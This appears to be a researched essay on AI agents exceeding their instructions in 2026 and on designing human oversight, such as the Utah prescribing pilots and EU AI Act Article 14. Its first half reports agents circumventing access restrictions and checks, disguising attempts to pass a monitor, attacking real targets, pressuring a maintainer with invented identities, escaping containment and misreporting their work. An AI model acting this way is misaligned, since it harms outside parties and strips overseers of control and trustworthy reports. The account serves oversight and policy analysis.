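OpenAI's agents also exceeded their task on American government websites that summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes a case in which the agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to.

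### A model that posted its results publicly

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work by itself for very long periods. In one test, it looked for faster ways to train a small language model, a task that is also a public contest. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a way around restrictions designed to block outside access, whereas earlier models had given up when they met those restrictions.

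OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later records cite it. In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When an automated check blocked it, it disguised its next attempt and told the user in its comments that it was doing so to get past the check. Such comments are little help if an agent works for hours while nobody reads them.

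OpenAI noticed these problems itself and paused access to the model. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the new one to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it and alert the user. When the company replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and it judged all the misses to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop. The command timed out, so the low rating fits the result better than the risk.

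By 20 July, OpenAI had restored limited access for several weeks and had not seen any serious circumvention of the safeguards in that time.

### The UK institute's 122 test runs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test in which agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. According to OpenAI's account of the tests, the agents had permission to attack only that network. In ten of 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 such actions by two of the seven models tested.

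| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but says that several cases came close and that preventing harm depended on someone being vigilant.

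Mythos 5 exceeded its task in about a fifth of its runs, but this figure is a poor guide to other settings. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

AISI had also made such behaviour easier by deliberately giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' filters, and by not telling the agents how they could use the connection. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within its limits. The mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also went too far in runs with correct instructions. AISI can't yet say when an agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it thought they were part of the test.

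The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so the activity could continue for up to three days.

AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, in full simulation. Without being asked, the model carried out an attack of the same general kind in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in some tests the model continued after AISI had told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside its permission and went ahead anyway, for example because it considered the action harmless. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off. The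 model may have recognised the simulation and been right that the action was harmless, but it still disregarded an explicit limit.

### Misunderstanding, forbidden means and faulty set-ups

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what AISI reported "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher did not want. The label is apt, but departures from instructions have at least three causes.

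An agent may misread what it has permission to do. An OpenAI model had two sets of instructions about where to post its results and followed the wrong one. A new employee could make the same mistake, and stating which instructions took priority might have prevented it.

An agent may also pursue its task by forbidden means. The conflicting instructions explain why OpenAI's model tried to post on GitHub, but not why it worked for an hour to get past a restriction that blocked it. GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks are the clearest example, because the model had identified some of its actions as out of scope. The Medicare agent is probably another example. The published accounts don't give its exact instructions, but it broke into one agency's portal after failing to get non-public data from another agency.

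Finally, a system may exceed its instructions because people set it up badly. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* describes two xAI assistants that made 31 unapproved attempts in five days to access data such as a company's email and calendars. An employee had refused one bot's offers of recurring tasks four times in an afternoon, and it had replied that it would stop offering them. xAI traced the access attempts to a built-in feature, on by default, that checks connected services in the background. The bot's reply apparently had no effect on this feature. NewCore, the security company that reported the attempts, has an interest in the story because its own software blocked them all, but xAI confirmed the cause.

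A tester can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If clearer instructions stop the behaviour, the agent had probably misread its scope. If the behaviour continues despite a plainly stated limit, better wording won't solve the problem. If correcting a setting stops it, the set-up was at least partly at fault.

Many real cases have more than one cause. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. People had made the error, but a less persistent model might never have found it.

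### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it told users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose its actions.

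The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain finds it hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. An agent that stops at every obstacle is of little use, because many are trivial, such as a page that fails to load. But an agent that has learned to keep going may treat a refusal of permission as just another obstacle to get past.

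OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models after the September incident. It had its own agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October without internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

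On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The company had meanwhile built Control Room, a central system that watches its models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. However, the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

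These omissions matter even to someone who uses an agent only for advice. If a bank's agent can't open an applicant's bank statements and recommends refusing the loan without mentioning this, the loan officer has no reason to look for the statements herself.

### How far people regained control

In most of the main cases, people stopped the activity or withdrew the system, though nobody stopped the Medicare agent during its breach. People could also still configure the systems. OpenAI retrained a model, cut off internet access and withheld a release. These responses don't fit the claim that humans can no longer control and configure such systems at all.

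But people often failed to stop or correct a system before its output took effect. A pause in September came too late to undo what an agent had done in June, and OpenAI could not take back a method that other contestants had already read. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI says it contained the September incident, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that its kill switch failed.

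Most of the serious cases arose in tests or internal use, often with safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often a public product would behave this way. Such behaviour also occurs in ordinary use, however. TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) describes an agent that found no free place and exploited a flaw in the live booking system to jump the queue.

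Nobody can calculate a reliable rate of such incidents from the known cases, because a case becomes known only if someone looks for it and then discloses it. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, but it did not confirm another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, until Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that reporting such breaches was currently at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it. In November, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, the government accepted a review's recommendation to make reporting mandatory. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

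People had already given each of these models the power to act by connecting it to the internet, company accounts or other software, so none of these cases shows an advice-only system acquiring that power. A sepsis alert that only calculates a score cannot break into a portal, however good its predictions become. A hospital that replaces the alert with a language model and lets that model search for records has built an agent, even if the doctor still receives only a recommendation.

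## Which decisions need a person, and what helps that person decide

A company can have good reason to give a system the power to act. Some decisions can't wait for a person, and others are so routine that a person's review may add more delay and error than it removes.

### Braking before the driver can

At 50 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes a second and a half to notice a stopped car and press the brake travels about 21 metres before her car begins to slow. Automatic emergency braking removes most of that delay.

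Some cars have only forward collision warning, which beeps and leaves the braking to the driver, while others also brake automatically. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by car insurers, compared the crash records of cars with and without these systems. Compared with cars that had neither system, those with the warning alone ran into the vehicle in front 27 per cent less often, and those that also braked automatically did so 50 per cent less often. People who buy safety equipment may be more careful drivers, but that would affect both figures, so the gap between them is a reasonable first estimate of how much protection is lost by leaving the braking to the driver.

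Methnani and colleagues write that in such situations autonomy is "more of a necessity than a convenience". Emergency braking is also simpler than most decisions in a hospital or a bank. No driver wants to hit the car in front, so nobody disputes the goal. Engineers can stage the same emergency thousands of times on a test track. A false alarm usually causes no more than a jolt, although it can lead to a collision from behind.

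### Renewing prescriptions without a doctor

The argument for leaving people out of repeat prescriptions is that they often have little to decide. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Normally only licensed professionals may do this, but the state can suspend such rules for a trial. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

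A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illnesses. The software checks her answers and data from a national prescription database against clinical guidelines. It then either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can refer a renewal back to a doctor.

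Doctronic argues that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, or after a standard set of questions. If so, using software instead of doctors for this task loses little judgement. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas, and a patient who waits for a renewal may run out of a drug she needs. This is a good argument for trying the software, but it doesn't justify the claim by one of Doctronic's founders, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, that the software is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

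The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases. In October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began a similar pilot in which software writes first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes its terms.

| What doctors review | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, acne treatments |
|---|---|---|
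| Every prescription, before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| A monthly sample | 5–10% | At least 10% |

Press accounts of the Doctronic phases differ from the agreement. Becker's Hospital Review reports that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The original list has nine classes, so doctors would check 2,250 prescriptions before the software worked alone. That would be far more thorough than covering 250 patients in total, which is little more than one patient for each of the 192 drugs on the list.

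Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The software recommended a renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of these recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor then looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97 per cent of cases. The software passed the remaining 28 per cent of requests to a doctor, who considered 31 per cent of these referrals overly cautious.

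The 97 per cent figure was calculated in a way that favours the software. A second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had hesitated, so the second opinions could raise the figure above 91 per cent but never lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case by the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewers might not know that anything was missing. The state has since started an independent review.

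About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's progress page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers who attacked the software had found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. In August the pilot was still in its first phase, so the published results show how often doctors accepted the software's work, not how patients fare when no doctor checks it.

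### When a second check adds errors

People and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone, and a simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong recommendations but also overturns a share *f* of its right ones. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

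If the system is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and a reviewer catches half of its errors, she prevents one error per 100 cases. But if she also overturns more than about 1 per cent of the correct recommendations, she causes more errors than she prevents. If the system is wrong in only 0.2 per cent of cases, that limit falls to 0.1 per cent, which few people could meet.

But some errors do more harm than others. If a wrong renewal does twenty times as much harm as a needless delay, the left side of the formula is twenty times larger, and the reviewer in the first example could hold up a fifth of the correct renewals and still do more good than harm.

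For every 100 renewals that Doctronic's software recommended, doctors questioned nine. A second doctor would have let about six of those go ahead. If the second doctors were right, the review caused two needless delays for every renewal that needed more information. Those delays are probably justified for apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause dangerous bleeding, but not for most vitamin D supplements. The original list contains both, so a single rule for all 192 drugs is likely to give some too much review and others too little.

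Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many of its referrals overcautious. This would save time, but unless the software also got better at identifying the renewals a doctor ought to see, it would approve more of them. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state considers overcaution appropriate for a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it.

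### What a person adds

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. It asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal is a clinical decision in which a doctor reassesses the dose, looks for side effects and checks that the drug still works. If the board is right, renewals are not necessarily low-risk just because doctors often treat them as "routine".

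A short trial can easily miss rare failures. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in a thousand. The chance that doctors see no such mistake among the first 250 patients is 0.999<sup>250</sup>, or 78 per cent. After 1,250 patients, it is still 29 per cent. In the third phase, a monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent would miss at least nine out of ten dangerous renewals. Somebody would have to notice the harm in another way, such as through a patient's complaint.

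A person is a good safeguard against rare failures only if she can recognise them. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that AI systems rarely give their users a sign that something is wrong. Users of other tools usually get some warning. A damaged shovel feels wrong in the hand, and a radiologist who sees a patient breathe during a scan knows the image will be blurred. But a wrong risk score looks like a right one. The system's confidence is also a poor guide, because small changes to an input can make it give a wildly wrong answer with high confidence. A doctor who relies on the score therefore needs a separate signal, such as a warning that this patient differs from those in the training data.

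Some decisions also depend on values that people dispute. If two patients need the last bed in intensive care, a hospital can favour the sicker one or the one more likely to survive, and testing can't settle which is right. Lozano (2026), in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation*, cites the philosopher Adela Cortina's distinction between using intelligent systems to aid a decision and delegating to them decisions that affect people's lives. He also separates describing moral judgement from justifying it. A system trained on doctors' past choices might correctly predict which patient they would pick without showing that they ought to pick that patient.

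People can settle the values in advance, for example by adopting "sickest first", and let the system apply them. This works for the cases they had in mind when they chose the rule. It works less well when the sickest patient has said that she doesn't want intensive care, and somebody has to notice that the rule no longer fits. Lozano asks for more than a doctor in the loop. He wants the people affected to take part in the discussion, so a doctor who applies her private values to every patient wouldn't meet his standard either.

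A person can also answer for a decision. Methnani and colleagues distinguish several kinds of accountability, including legal accountability to courts and professional accountability to bodies that enforce a code of conduct. Under Utah's agreement with Doctronic, patients keep their right to sue the company, but the state won't enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor who is merely the named prescriber and doesn't deal directly with the patient. A doctor who phones the patient to check something appears to lose this protection, so the agreement may discourage useful checks.

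### Meaningful human control

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test to make precise the idea of "meaningful human control", which came from the debate on autonomous weapons. The test doesn't depend on whether a person is present. Its two conditions are called tracking and tracing.

The tracking condition requires the system, including the people and organisations around the machine, to respond to the reasons that matter to the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a reason changes, the system's behaviour should change too. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

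Automatic emergency braking can meet both conditions without a person in the loop. The car brakes for the same reason its driver would, and its engineers understand its limits and take responsibility for them. A loan officer who signs every refusal without reading the file fails the tracking condition, because a good reason to approve an applicant would not change the result. She may also fail the tracing condition if neither she nor anyone else at the bank understands the score.

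Tracing is also the weaker point of the Utah pilots. Each of Nolla's prescriptions carries a clinician's name, but no person writes it or makes the decision. Doctronic has promised to log every decision point in its software, which would help an investigator find out what happened. But a log identifies a responsible person only if someone has already accepted responsibility. Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients, according to TechTarget.

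The two conditions are hard to apply as a yes-or-no test because people often disagree about which reasons are relevant and whose they are. For example, a bank wants to avoid defaults and an applicant wants a fair hearing, and a score can track the bank's reason perfectly without tracking the applicant's at all.

### Passing control back and forth

Methnani and colleagues want to put meaningful human control into practice through variable autonomy, which means that a system's level of autonomy can change while it runs. A person can take over or give up control of the whole system or one part of it. For example, the operator of an underwater vehicle might let it cruise through open water by itself but steer it by hand near a cable, saving her attention for when it is needed. The designers have to decide in advance which parts can switch between human and automatic control, in what circumstances,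 and what the operator must know to take over.

In the Doctronic pilot, the software hands control to a doctor case by case. For instance, it must refer a case if the national database shows a newer prescription with a different dose. A fixed trigger like this is more reliable than the software's own assessment of whether it can handle a case, because the software may fail to refer the cases it misunderstands.

 

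Handing over control takes time because the person who receives it has to work out what is going on. The operator of the Uber test car had 0.2 seconds to do so. Variable autonomy therefore works much better for prescribing a drug, which can wait an hour for a doctor, than for avoiding a collision. Variable autonomy also gives people a reason to stay out of the loop for longer and longer, since every handover interrupts their other work.

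### Thinking before seeing the advice

When a person has to decide, deployers can try to keep the system's advice from replacing her judgement. Mitchell and colleagues list measures for this, some for developers and some for the organisations that use the systems. One is to have the user record her own decision before she sees the recommendation. She can then compare her decision with the advice, and an auditor can use the record to see how often she changed her mind and whether the change was an improvement. But she has to do the whole task every time, so the system saves her little work.

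In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to stop people from accepting an AI's advice too readily. The 199 participants used the advice to replace high-carbohydrate ingredients in meals. Some had to decide before seeing it, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These three groups followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw a recommendation with an explanation. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking, so these methods may be least helpful to the people who rely most on the system.

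Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who noted their own findings before seeing the tool's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. In the formula above, deciding first can raise both *c* and *f*. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how good the system is and how much its errors matter.

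Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking short questions at high-stakes moments, such as "What evidence would change your mind?" These questions interrupt quick, habitual approval. They would probably stop working if they appeared with every request, because people would learn to click past them as they do with other prompts.

An adviser could go further and only ask questions, as the proposed SocrAI would. It would give no recommendation to copy, so users would have to supply the reasons themselves. Valdemar Danry and colleagues tested a simpler version in 2023. They showed 204 people statements on divisive subjects and asked whether the reasoning was valid. People noticed flawed reasoning more often when an AI system turned its analysis into a question than when it told them the answer and explained it. But the system was always correct in this experiment, and a misleading question might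 steer people just as effectively as a good one. Questions also take time, which rules them out for emergencies and for reviewers with a hundred cases an hour.

Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Mitchell and colleagues write that people prefer and trust flattering models over less flattering ones. A company that sells a chatbot to the public therefore has a commercial reason to leave out designs that reduce over-reliance. A hospital is in a better position because it can require its doctors to use a tool they find irritating. But the doctors will find ways around the tool unless the hospital explains why they have to use it.

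### Testing and training the reviewers

Deployers can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors among the real cases. Airports already do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses planted errors should get a break, a different task or more training.

A few planted errors aren't enough to judge one person. If a doctor catches 16 out of 20, her true detection rate could be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent. Planting more errors gives a better estimate but takes up more of her time, and the hospital has to make sure none of them reaches a patient. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that data on reviewers' performance is a form of workplace surveillance. If managers use it to decide on promotions, reviewers will learn to spot planted errors instead of real ones.

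Staff can preserve their skill at checking the system by regularly doing the task without it, but this can harm the people they serve. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI than without it, so a practice day without AI could mean a missed polyp. Simulated cases avoid this risk but are less realistic. How much practice people need is also uncertain, since the evidence of lasting skill loss is weak. Buijsman and colleagues point out that some losses don't matter. A programmer who forgets how to write a routine by hand may be no worse off if she works better with the AI assistant than she ever did alone. Practice is most useful for the skills people need to notice and correct the system's errors.

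Deployers can also limit what a system may do without approval, so that people review fewer, more important decisions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest showing related actions together as one finished piece of work, and leaving checks that need no judgement to ordinary software. Claude Code's users rejected whole plans far more often than single commands, which supports reviewing related actions together. Deciding which actions need approval is difficult. Utah's list excludes controlled substances but originally included flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms. The state later removed two drugs from the list.

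Limits can also loosen over time. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a system after the authorities have accepted it, and those changes get less scrutiny than the original system did. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Utah announced three more pilots in its programme in October 2026, including one in which software drafts exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy.

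None of these measures helps much if the reviewer gains from approving. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want organisations to give oversight to people with no stake in the result, and to drop productivity targets that penalise careful checking. Doctronic doesn't meet this standard, because its own doctors review its renewals. Nolla's pilot comes closer, because a physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews.

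### Article 14 and the case against oversight rules

The EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include software that scores people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The extent of these requirements depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

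These duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems such as credit scoring. An amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices.

Article 14 sets out what overseers should be able to do, but Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do it. For example, overseers are meant to stay aware of automation bias, yet the doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse with faulty advice despite their training.

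Ben Green raised a more fundamental objection in 2022, after examining 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people can't do what most of these policies expect of them. In his view, the policies then do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can introduce a dubious algorithm by promising that an official will check it, then blame the official when it fails. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show by experiment that the planned oversight works. The public would then decide whether to accept the algorithm.

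One reply, roughly the position of Mitchell and colleagues, is that oversight fails because organisations design it badly. This is compatible with Green's position if somebody tests the improved designs. The evidence for those designs is uneven, so it would be a mistake to assume that they work because they sound sensible.

Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that it sets requirements for risk management, data quality and accuracy besides those in Article 14, so a developer can't offer a human reviewer in place of a sound system. This answers part of Green's objection, but a regulator may still be more lenient about accuracy if it believes a person will catch the errors.

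A human reviewer also gives the people affected someone to appeal to. An applicant with a wrong score needs an officer who can hear her side and reverse the refusal, even if that officer is poor at spotting errors unprompted. This is a strong reason to keep a person available, but not to have one sign every decision. A bank could automate routine approvals and have its officers spend their time on refusals and complaints, where the applicant can tell them what the system got wrong.

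Green's worry fits the Utah dispute quite well. When the licensing board asked for the pilot's suspension, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. To its credit, the state has published the doctors' agreement rates and set up a joint working group with the board. But agreement doesn't show that the doctors would have noticed a dangerous renewal. Doctronic could have tested this in the first phase by planting unsafe renewals among the real ones and counting how many its doctors stopped.
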